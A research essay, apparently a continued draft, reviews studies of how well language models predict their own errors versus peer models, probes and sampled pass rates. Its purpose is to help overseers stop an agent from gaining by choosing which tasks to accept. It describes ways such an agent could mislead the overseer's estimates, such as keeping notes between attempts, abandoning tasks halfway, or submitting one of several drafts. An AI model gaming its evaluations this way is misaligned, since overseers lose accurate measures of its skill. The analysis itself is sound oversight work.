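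An overseer who wants to limit selection should use the gain in Brier score, not the share of headroom, because the largest possible advantage depends on the size of the prediction gap. A probe that supplies 95% of a tiny headroom gives an agent little to exploit. When GPT-OSS-20B failed 13.4% of the MATH problems, a perfect forecast could have improved the Brier score by at most 0.116 over a risk model that predicted the same rate for every problem. At an 8% failure rate, the limit would be 0.074, so the same share of headroom would mean a smaller gap and less room for selection.

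## Models predicting their own and each other's errors

A text classifier trained on a few thousand questions misses much of what makes a question hard. Another language model might detect that a question requires two facts at once, or that its wording tends to cause a common mistake. An overseer could have a peer model read each task and add its forecast to the adjustment features. If the agent's own signals then added no predictive power beyond that forecast, the peer model would have closed the prediction gap.

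### Two large models trained on both records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a language model has any advantage in predicting its own errors. They had models answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and a judge model that had the correct answers marked the responses. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, each on about 10,000 marked questions. Each model learned to read a question and estimate the probability that it would answer correctly and, in a separate run, the probability that the other model would.

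In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in another it also saw the response. The test used about 3,500 further questions.

| Model being predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
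| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Llama predicted its own results from the question alone with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2%. Always predicting success would have done as well, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly. The AUROCs are more informative, and they are also nearly equal.

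Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama predicted them, by 0.031 in AUROC. That lead could come from self-knowledge or from Qwen being the better predictor in general. Qwen also led by 0.006 when both models predicted Llama's results. Half the difference between the two leads, about 0.01, roughly estimates how much a model gains from predicting itself. The same calculation gives less than 0.01 for two pairs of smaller models. With 3,500 test questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

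Xiao and colleagues report similar accuracy figures for more models, again predicting from the question alone. They made comparisons within a group of three large models and a group of four small ones. Four of the seven models predicted their own errors more accurately than the others in their group did, when about two would be expected by chance, but none led the runner-up by more than 1.5 percentage points.

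When the predictors could see the response, Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute a similar result in a smaller pair of models to the stronger model's better knowledge of the right answers. Fine-tuning does not seem to mask an advantage in judging one's own answers. When five untrained models judged their own and each other's responses, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with an AUROC of 0.794 for its own responses and 0.819 to 0.844 for the others'.

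### A predictor trained on eight models

Since a peer did about as well as the model itself, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. On Llama3.1-8B's responses to MMLU questions, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.805 for verbal confidence, a percentage that a model states after seeing the response. The study's discussion suggests that this percentage came from an untrained Qwen3-8B rating Llama's answers, not from Llama rating its own. Llama's untrained judgement of its own answers, measured by the probability it put on "yes", scored 0.717.

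Regardless of which model stated the confidence, the comparison shows only that the trained predictor ranks answers better than that confidence does. It does not show whether adding the confidence would improve the predictor.

The 0.890 also depends on reading the response. Xiao and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributed for Llama3.1-8B:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama's record only | Trained on eight models' records |
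|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

An agent has not yet written a response when it accepts or declines a task at the outset, so the relevant figure is 0.781. An overseer also has a reason to avoid predictors that read the response. A more skilful agent writes better responses, so such a predictor forecasts fewer failures, and adjusting for its forecasts removes the skill difference the overseer wanted to measure.

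The same objection applies to a method that needs no training and no marked answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a peer model the question and the finished answer, and measure how improbable the answer's words are under the peer model. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty about its words. On TriviaQA, the answering model's own signals often did better. When Llama-3-8B answered and Qwen2.5-7B checked, the improbability of the answer's words had an AUROC of 0.885 under Llama and 0.772 under Qwen. The method can direct a reviewer to doubtful work, but its score depends on the answer as well as the difficulty of the task.

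Most of what the eight-model predictor learned applies to models in general. In the version given the question and the chosen option, removing the target model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The full predictor scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model whose record was not used in its training, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Language models evidently tend to fail on the same questions, which complicates any comparison between a model and its peers.

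### How agreement can hide private information

Ashuach and colleagues argue that these shared failures could hide private information. They trained two kinds of probe to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe reads the target's activations at the end of the question, and an external probe reads another model's activations for the same question. Both learn from the target's record of right and wrong answers, so they differ only in which model's activations they read.

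The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three question sets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school problems). Over all questions, the best external probe generally matched the self-probe. The exception was Gemma, whose self-probe led by about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best external predictor of the other models' failures, so its lead may only mean that it represents questions well.

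Any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If a peer's activations indicate whether the peer will succeed, an external probe can use the peer's likely success as a stand-in for the target's.

Suppose that a target and a peer each answer half of the questions correctly, and that their results match on 80% of them. The external probe reads the peer's success perfectly and nothing else. The self-probe reads the target's success but makes errors on 20% of questions, spread evenly over those where the models agree and those where they disagree. The AUROCs are:

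| Predictor | All questions | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| External probe | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-probe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both combined | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Same forecast for every question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two probes perform equally well over all questions, but combining them lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.118, which suggests that the target's activations contain information that the peer's lack. If the overseer's risk model already used the external probe, an agent that could also use the self-probe's information would gain a selection advantage of about 19 percentage points by accepting half of the tasks.

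This weakens the conclusion Xiao and colleagues drew from their comparisons. They showed that a peer can predict a model's errors about as well as the model can, but the peer's predictions and the model's might be correct on different questions.

### Testing where the models disagree

To remove the peer's success as a stand-in for the model's own, Ashuach and colleagues scored both probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On those questions, predicting the model's success from the peer's always gives the wrong answer.

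They trained the probes on all kinds of questions and did not retrain them on the disagreements. Among disagreements, the target fails exactly when the peer succeeds. An external probe trained on disagreements could therefore learn to detect the peer's success and predict the opposite for the target. In the example, this would raise its AUROC from 0 to 1 without any information from the target's activations.

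On factual questions, self-probes outperformed external probes in all nine combinations of model and question set. Ashuach and colleagues report that the self-probe closed about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The self-probe's AUROC was usually 0.015 to 0.035 higher. Self-probes also led in all nine cases when the probes were small neural networks instead of linear.

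The self-probes had no advantage in mathematics. The evidence for this is stronger on MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on 2,500 to 3,000 questions, than on GSM1K, where they disagreed on only 142 to 216.

The factual advantage was near zero in the network's early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through, and grew towards the end. No layer showed a consistent advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the later activations reflect whether the model has retrieved the relevant fact. That would fit the difference between subjects, since two models may have memorised different facts but find the same problems hard to reason through. The experiment measured correlations and did not test whether retrieval produces the signal.

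Much of the self-probe's success on factual questions comes from what the question mentions. When the researchers gave the target only the names and nouns from each question, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. An overseer might be able to capture part of this signal by recording how obscure each question's subject is.

### What the disagreements can show

The disagreements can be identified only after both models have answered and their answers have been graded. An agent cannot choose its tasks from that group, and an overseer cannot assume that the gap between the probes on those tasks holds for all tasks. Multiplying that gap by the share of disagreements would not give the overall gap either, because the external probe may do better than the self-probe on the remaining tasks.

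Selecting questions by their outcome also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. In the example, a forecast that is the same for every question contains no information, yet its AUROC of 0.50 on the disagreements is 0.50 higher than the external probe's. The combined predictor, the best one available to the overseer, has an AUROC of only 0.32 there. A self-probe can therefore lead on this subset partly because the external probe can no longer rely on its stand-in.

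In a version of the experiment that included a larger peer, even the three main models' self-probes were not much better than guessing on factual disagreements. The published leads and percentages imply that their AUROCs averaged roughly 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.48 to 0.56 for the best external probes. At the best layers, the self-probes reached about 0.53 to 0.59.

A probe that scores above 0.50 on these questions must still have picked up something about which of the two models would fail. One model answers each question correctly and the other doesn't, so difficulty that affects both equally cannot help the probe. The probe might be using private information, but it might also be using a pattern that an overseer could record, such as one model being better at geography.

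Ashuach and colleagues consider another objection, that questions near the edge of the models' abilities are unusual in a way that might favour self-probes. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes' performance fell more. This is a reasonable answer if the concern is only difficulty, but the external probes' performance would fall more anyway, because the test leaves out every question on which the peer's success is a correct guide.

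They also repeated the experiment with Qwen-3-32B, which is more than three times as large as the other models. As a target, it had a self-probe lead of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka or in mathematics. When they added it as a peer for the three smaller models, all nine factual leads remained positive and seven were statistically significant. The pattern is not confined to the smallest models. However, on questions where the models disagree, the larger peer's own success is as misleading as any other peer's.

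A more direct test would be conditional probing over all questions, with the peer's activations as the baseline. Ashuach and colleagues compared the probes separately, so their results are a good reason to run that test on factual tasks but do not show what the result would be.

### Overseers with and without a peer model

An overseer can use a peer model to predict an agent's errors without access to the agent's internals. An external probe requires only the peer's activations, which any open-weight model provides, and a graded record of the agent's attempts. The overseer would train the peer on the tasks without the agent's responses and add its forecast to the risk model.

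Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the peer's forecast would rank question-answering tasks about as well as the agent's own. Most of a probe's apparent advantage over question length or word counts could then disappear. Ashuach and colleagues' results on factual tasks are a reason to keep testing the agent's signals after adding the peer's forecast, especially if the work depends on recalling particular facts. A peer may be enough for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues did not test programming, which can require both recalling how a library works and reasoning about code.

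A predictor trained on other models' records could help an overseer who has few results for a new agent, but the predictor's probabilities may need correcting. When Xiao and colleagues applied their MMLU predictor to responses to TriviaQA questions, it ranked them as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Recalibrating them using 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

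An overseer who cannot run a large peer can predict errors with a small text encoder, a program that turns a question into numbers. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025), an encoder with 22.7 million parameters predicted whether Llama-3-8B, a model several hundred times larger, would answer correctly. Given only the question, the encoder had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. Seo and colleagues compared it with a probe of Llama's activations on four of those sets, and the probe's AUROC was about 0.06 to 0.15 higher.

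The size of that lead depends on what the encoder could learn in training. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the encoder scored 0.83 and the probe 0.89. When Seo and colleagues divided the questions so that the training and test sets covered different subjects, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, and the lead grew from 0.06 to about 0.13. It grew because the encoder could no longer rely on knowing which subjects Llama was bad at, not because Llama had gained private information.

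A gap measured against a small encoder is therefore weak evidence that the agent has information nobody else could get.

An overseer who can't run a peer model or inspect the agent's internals may still learn something from what the agent writes. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its answers, using models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its verdict. Other models then predict, with and without seeing the explanation, its verdict on a similar patient who differs in at most two recorded features.

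The models' own explanations closed 30% to 36% of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and perfect prediction. Explanations from models in other families that had given the same verdict closed 28% to 33%. Self-explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family, even when the outside explainer was a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the predictors were forecasting the model's verdict, right or wrong, so a model that can describe how it makes decisions may still be unable to tell which of them are wrong.

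## Pass rates from repeated sampling

Any single signal gives at best a lower limit on how well an agent could estimate its chance of failure, because a better signal might exist. Repeated attempts at the same tasks give an upper limit.

A task's true pass rate is the share of successes over an unlimited number of attempts. An overseer estimates it with a sampled pass rate, measured over k attempts with the same prompt and settings. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the true rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. The earlier formulas predict failure, so p here is a task's true chance of failure, which is one minus its true pass rate.

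### Sampling error

The standard error of a rate from k independent attempts, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is

√( p(1 − p) / k )

For a task that fails half the time, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is 25 percentage points with 4 attempts and 9 with 32. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

In the earlier example, the risk model gives a group of tasks a 20% chance of failure, but half of them fail 10% of the time and half fail 30% of the time. The harder tasks succeed on all four attempts 24% of the time. They therefore make up 27% of the tasks with four successes, and the next attempt at a task with four successes fails 15% of the time. Using the observed failure rate as the prediction would give these tasks a 0% chance of failure. Across the whole group, such predictions would have a Brier score of 0.188, worse than the risk model's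 0.160.

An agent that knows how much the tasks vary can correct for this by moving each observed rate towards 20%. The table shows what it could then gain from earlier attempts if it accepts half of the tasks.

| Earlier attempts per task | Standard error if the task fails 10% of the time | Standard error if it fails 30% of the time | Prediction gap | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 points | 23 points | 0.0022 | 4.0 points |
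| 32 | 5 points | 8 points | 0.0079 | 8.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 10 points |

### Leaving out the attempt being predicted

A pass rate must not include the attempt it is used to predict. Suppose the model fails every task 20% of the time, so no task is harder than another. An analyst makes four attempts at each task and uses the failure rate over all four to predict each one. The Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for a risk model that predicts 20% for every task, because each prediction includes the outcome it is scored against. The difference of 0.04 looks like a gap that allows an advantage of up to 20 points. If the analyst predicts each attempt from the other three, the score is 0.21 and the false gap disappears.

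Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect on tau2-bench, a set of tool-use tasks in areas such as retail and telecoms, with about four runs per task for each agent. Failure rates that included the run being scored had a median AUROC of 0.954. Leaving that run out lowered the median to 0.855.

### The true pass rate as a ceiling

If the prompt and settings are fixed and every attempt starts fresh, attempts at the same task differ in outcome only because of random choices made during each attempt. A signal measured beforehand, such as a probe score or a stated confidence, can't contain those choices. It may help someone estimate the task's pass rate p, but it can't improve the predictions of someone who already knows p.

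So q, the chance of failure given X and S, is the average of p over tasks with the same X and S. Writing p − r as (p − q) + (q − r), then squaring and averaging, gives

mean of (p − r)² = mean of (q − r)² + mean of (p − q)²

The cross term averages zero, as it did when we split the gap earlier. The first term on the right is the prediction gap, and the other term cannot be negative. The gap is therefore at most the mean of (p − r)² for any signal, including signals nobody has thought of measuring.

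In the example, the ceiling is 0.010. The earlier ceiling of 0.160, the risk model's entire Brier score, was for an agent that foresees every outcome. The 0.150 difference is due to luck that no agent could predict before starting.

If the ceiling is low, an overseer can stop searching for signals. A high ceiling is harder to interpret because p also reflects everything an outsider could learn about the task. The agent may still have no usable signal, and better records might bring r much closer to p. But the overseer should not add the agent's own pass rate to the risk model, because that would remove the agent's skill from the comparison. A predictor that reads the agent's responses has the same problem.

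Ceilings on real benchmarks can be much higher than 0.010 when the overseer adjusts for nothing. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a beta distribution set only by a model's average accuracy fits the spread of its pass rates across questions well. That distribution implies that half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between questions and half from chance. For a model that fails 20% of questions, the ceiling would be 0.08.

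Agent tasks may vary even more. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, an agent benchmark where 58% of runs failed. About 70% of the variation in outcomes was between combinations of model and task, so the ceiling is roughly 0.17 for an overseer who always predicts a 58% chance of failure. However, an overseer can see much of this variation from outside the model. Failure rates rose from 31% to 71% to 96% across the benchmark's three difficulty tiers, so the ceiling would be lower for an overseer who recorded the tier.

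### Estimating the ceiling from two attempts

Nobody observes p, but two attempts at each task are enough to estimate the mean of (p − r)². Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outcomes, again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For a given task, each residual Y − r averages p − r. The attempts are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

mean of (Y₁ − r)(Y₂ − r) = (p − r)²

Averaging the product over many tasks therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the ceiling. Squaring a single residual would overestimate it, because the square averages (p − r)² + p(1 − p), and the p(1 − p) term comes from luck.

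For 1,000 tasks rated at 20%, the expected results are:

| Result of two attempts | Product of residuals | Tasks, if all fail 20% of the time | Tasks, if half fail 10% and half 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.64 | 40 | 50 |
| One fails | −0.16 | 320 | 300 |
| Neither fails | 0.04 | 640 | 650 |
| Average product | | 0 | 0.010 |

The varied tasks produce ten more double failures, because the harder half contributes 45 and the easier half 5. The standard error of the average product is about 0.0054, so an estimate of 0.010 from 1,000 tasks could be due to chance. With 4,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.0027 and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.005 to 0.015, which corresponds to a limit of 7 to 12 points for an agent that accepts half of its tasks.

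Four attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would give a slightly lower standard error, 0.0024, with half as many attempts in total. Each task gives six pairs, and the analyst averages the product over all of them. The reduction in attempts may be smaller in practice, because this example puts every task's p exactly ten points from r, whereas real tasks differ in that distance. Only adding more tasks reduces the error from that variation.

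When each task is attempted several times, the average squared distance between the tasks' observed failure rates and r overestimates the ceiling by the average of p(1 − p)/k. With four attempts per task, the estimate in the example would be 0.0475 instead of 0.010, and adding more tasks would not reduce the error. Wang tested a similar estimate of how much the difference between two models varied from problem to problem, using 500 competition mathematics problems with five attempts at each. Without a correction for the small number of attempts, the estimate was off by about 70%, even when resampling expanded the set to 2,000 problems.

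*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses the same product of residuals to build confidence intervals for true probabilities. Measuring how close a prediction is to the true probability requires assumptions about those probabilities when each case has a single outcome, but not when each case has a pair of outcomes.

The researchers also trained image classifiers on pairs of labels that different people had given to the same photograph. The best of these classifiers estimated its average squared distance from the true label probabilities at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. For a set of eight ordinary classifiers, the estimate based on their disagreement was 0.014, and the actual figure was 0.053.

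### Where the ceiling fails

Once an attempt has started, some of the chance events that affect its outcome have already happened, so a signal measured during the attempt can predict the outcome better than p does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs by the same model at the same programming task. Predictors based on the first two turns had an AUROC of 0.517, and those based on the first twenty had an AUROC of 0.653. On LiveClawBench, however, predictions based on the failure rate of the model's other runs at the task improved little when the record of the current run was added. The AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103. Even so, the ceiling does not apply to an agent that may abandon tasks halfway.

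The two attempts must also be independent. If an agent keeps notes from its first attempt, they may help it succeed at the second. Suppose this turns 10 of the 50 double failures in the example into single failures. The estimated ceiling drops from 0.010 to 0.002, and the overseer wrongly concludes that selection is hardly possible. A shared environment can instead make the estimate too high, for example when a test server outage makes both attempts fail. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also assumes fresh attempts with a fixed chance of success, and excludes agents that reflect on earlier attempts or repair code using its error messages.

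The environment can also change between the test and the real work. An agent that sees the server is down before accepting a task has information that the task's usual pass rate doesn't reflect.

p depends on the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8 came from variation between attempts at the same question, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions. If the model always chose the likeliest word, its attempts would normally be identical, p would be 0 or 1, and the ceiling would rise to the risk model's Brier score.

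An overseer should therefore estimate the ceiling with the settings that the agent will use at work, and should not mix settings. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), each set of attempts included one that always took the most likely word and others sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the usual formula for sampling error did not apply. If the agent submits the most common of 40 answers, one attempt means generating all 40 and choosing the most common, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time will be right much more often by majority vote.

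### Predicting pass rates without sampling

Repeated attempts take a lot of compute, so researchers besides Lugoloobi and colleagues have tried to predict the results from activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a linear probe on the activations at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone, a weak baseline for the reasons given earlier, gave 0.657.

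In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict answer quality from a model's last layer. They called a question easy if the model answered it correctly on all three attempts. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, the AUROC was 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on ScienceQA, two general question sets, but 0.67 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Labels based on three attempts are rough, because a question that the model gets right 80% of the time would count as easy only about half the time, and no signal taken beforehand could predict when it would.

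*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) trains a probe on the number of successes and attempts for each prompt, so pass rates based on more attempts get more weight.

None of these comparisons shows how much the activations would add to a good outside predictor. Outsiders can sometimes predict pass rates well. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) had Gemini and Claude judge the difficulty of 128 mathematics problems from the text alone. Their judgements had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 with the pass rates of Llama-3-70B, but only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the much weaker Pythia models. Each problem had 10,000 stored attempts, so sampling error hardly affected these figures. For the weak models, a similar model's pass rates on the same problems were better predictors than the judgements. Across the model pairs tested, the correlations between pass rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. An overseer could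 adjust for a peer model's pass rate without adjusting away the agent's own skill.

### Rationing attempts

Most of this research aims to save computation by using it where it helps most. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning setting. This matched the strongest option's 92% accuracy on MATH at about 70% lower cost, and its 93% accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 at 37% lower cost.

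Bae studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. A common rule gives the hardest problems the most attempts. On problem sets that a model mostly failed, the best published version of this rule achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement over dividing the attempts equally, even when it used the true pass rates. It gave too many attempts to nearly hopeless problems, but an extra attempt helps most on problems of medium difficulty.

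When a checker could confirm each success, using a related model's past pass rates raised the share of problems that the smallest Pythia model solved, at an average of 16 attempts per problem, from 14% to 27%. The benefit disappeared when the rank correlation between the estimated and true pass rates fell below a threshold, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.55 depending on the problems and the method.

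*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to cut the average number of answers that Gemma3-4B generated per problem from 40 to 5.2 on 500 MATH problems, while accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.0%. The probe had learned to predict the human difficulty level printed with each problem. An overseer could record that level directly, so savings like these do not show that a model has private information.

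### Agreement among answers

Part of that saving came from a different signal, agreement among answers. On problems the probe rated as hard, Yoon and colleagues' method kept generating answers until enough of them agreed. Agreement is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. Unlike a pass rate, it doesn't require an answer key, a set of tests or some other way to mark each attempt.

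How often a model's sampled answers agree can differ widely from its pass rate. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten and a different wrong answer once, agreement is 90% and the pass rate is zero. Zhu and colleagues tested a measure of agreement as a predictor of whether a model would answer correctly three times out of three. The measure's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.81 on six question sets for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 0.51 to 0.60 for InternVL3-8B. Their activation-based predictor did better on every set for both models, though on GSM8K its lead for Qwen was only 0.02.

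Agreement among answers can still be a good guide to when more attempts won't help. Yoon and colleagues tested a rule that stops sampling once more than 95% of the answers agree. On the 500 MATH problems, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average number of answers per problem from 40 to 11 without lowering accuracy.

The main difference for an overseer is who can use each signal. An agent without an answer key cannot work out its pass rate, but it can draft several answers and decline the task if they conflict. If it drafts them before the attempt that counts, the ceiling still limits what it can gain. If it submits one of the drafts, it has chosen after seeing part of the result, and the ceiling for a single attempt no longer applies. Coding agents would find agreement harder to measure because two patches can differ in every line and both fix the bug, so they would have to compare what the patched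 programs do.

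## A probe tested against question difficulty

Most studies of failure probes score the probe and its baseline separately. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) instead puts facts about each question's difficulty into the baseline and then adds the model's activations, as conditional probing does. The probe uses activations from after the model has started to reason but before it states an answer, so the study also measures what a signal taken during an attempt can add.

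### The model and the task

The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which presents the Ouro family, this design lets a 2.6-billion-parameter model outperform ordinary models of up to 8 billion on reasoning-heavy tests. Kirin's probe is linear and takes 24,576 numbers as input, drawn from three layers on all four passes. A related probe that ranks finished answers also worked on an ordinary model, so such information can be read without looping.

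The task, Horizon Logic, is a synthetic set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. For example, one puzzle says that it is not raining and that it rains whenever the valve is not closed, so the valve must be closed. A program works out the correct option. The proof depth, the number of rules the solver must apply, ranges from 2 to 4. The model answered each question four times.

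Kirin read the first 48 tokens of each answer. This was the longest opening in which at least three-quarters of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. The test excluded answers that stated one within those 48 tokens. The baseline was token confidence, measured by the average and lowest log-probability of the same tokens.

On 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, a difference of 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365). But proof depth and question length alone, which anyone can record without access to the model, reached 0.686. Kirin ran that check only after seeing the main result, and so repeated the test on new questions with the analysis fixed in advance.

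### Adding difficulty to the baseline

The new set had 1,164 questions, all with a proof depth of 3 or 4. The larger baseline contained token confidence and six question features: length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The activations alone had an AUROC of 0.683.

| Baseline | Baseline alone | With activations from the first 48 tokens | Increase (95% interval) |
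|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and six question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same, plus activations at the end of the question | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

With the question features included, the baseline predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Combining the two gave a better score than either alone, which suggests that the activations contain information the baseline lacks. The method of combining the predictions also changed between the rows reporting 0.153 and 0.053, so Kirin does not conclude from that fall that two-thirds of the probe's information is about difficulty.

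The correct option is an unusual baseline feature. Kirin included it because the activations already carried information about it after 48 tokens. An overseer with an answer key could add it to the risk model after marking the work, but most coding tasks have no equivalent.

The interval for the increase of 0.053 runs from just below zero to about twice the estimate, so the activations may add nothing beyond difficulty or may add a useful amount. Kirin's plan calls such a result unresolved. Whether the interval includes zero depends on how the software breaks ties between groups of equal size when it splits the questions for training. That choice is arbitrary, and the interval lay entirely above zero in 16 of the 31 ways Kirin tried.

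The test is imprecise because only 59 of the 735 answers were wrong. AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, so each wrong answer accounts for 1/59 of the score, or 0.017. Moving three wrong answers from the lowest predicted risk to the highest would raise the AUROC by 0.051, almost all of the estimated increase. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of wrong answers, Kirin would have needed about 140 wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 0.053. At the same error rate, that would require roughly 1,800 test answers.

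Kirin reports these results as AUROCs and not as Brier scores, so they do not give a prediction gap or a limit on selection.

### Two answers to the same question

Difficulty cannot explain a difference between two answers to the same question, so Kirin tested the probe on such pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Token confidence and the question features did so in 52%. When Kirin used all 237 pairs in the set, scoring each question with a probe trained on other questions, the correct answer scored higher in 71% of pairs.

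Much of this success seems to come from how soon the model commits to an answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. Nearly all the conclusions came after the 48 tokens the probe read, so it may be detecting early signs that the model will commit quickly to a wrong answer.

Those signs are also visible in the text. Kirin fine-tuned Microsoft's small language model DeBERTa-v3-large to predict correctness from the question and the same 48 tokens. DeBERTa scored the correct answer higher in 72% of the 73 test pairs, and a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences did so in 75%. Across different questions, DeBERTa's AUROC was 0.701 and the probe's was 0.683. An overseer who can see the model's reasoning may therefore not need its activations.

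The results on the 599-question set were less consistent. DeBERTa at first matched the probe, with an AUROC of 0.770. But some answers in that set give one conclusion and later another, and Kirin had marked the last one. When Kirin marked the first conclusion instead, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compared a probe with a classifier given eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, using two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. At the end of the reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and the classifier had 0.77 to 0.78. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

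### Results on other problems and another model

Kirin repeated the test on 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the first 96 tokens. Ouro-RLTT gets about 95% of these problems right, so even this larger set had only 85 wrong answers among 1,907. The activations added 0.059 (interval −0.039 to 0.156) to a baseline of token confidence and problem features. When the probe compared a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem, it scored the correct one higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). Both results are inconclusive, because the first interval includes zero and the second includes 50%, which is chance.

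The same is true of the results for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the version of the model from before its last round of training. It answered the same 1,164 logic questions, but only 47% of its answers reached a conclusion within the token limit. Using 32 tokens, the probe picked the correct answer in 57% of 102 pairs (46% to 67%). Across questions, the activations added 0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076). In the 20 openings that Kirin read, the model was mostly still adding invented options to the question's list, so there may have been little reasoning for the probe to detect.

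Kirin also tested whether the early probe still helps once the model has finished several answers to a question. The baseline included the question features, each answer's length and token confidence, and how many of the other answers agreed with it. The test measured the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over every share of answers that could be kept. Adding the early probe changed this average by 0.04 percentage points on both the logic questions and GSM8K, in opposite directions, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The probe's remaining advantage is that it is available earlier. The baseline also included length and confidence, so the test does not show that agreement alone would have been enough.

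### Three errors in earlier versions

Earlier versions of Kirin's study reported stronger or differently measured results. Kirin traced the problems to three errors that an overseer could easily make in their own test.

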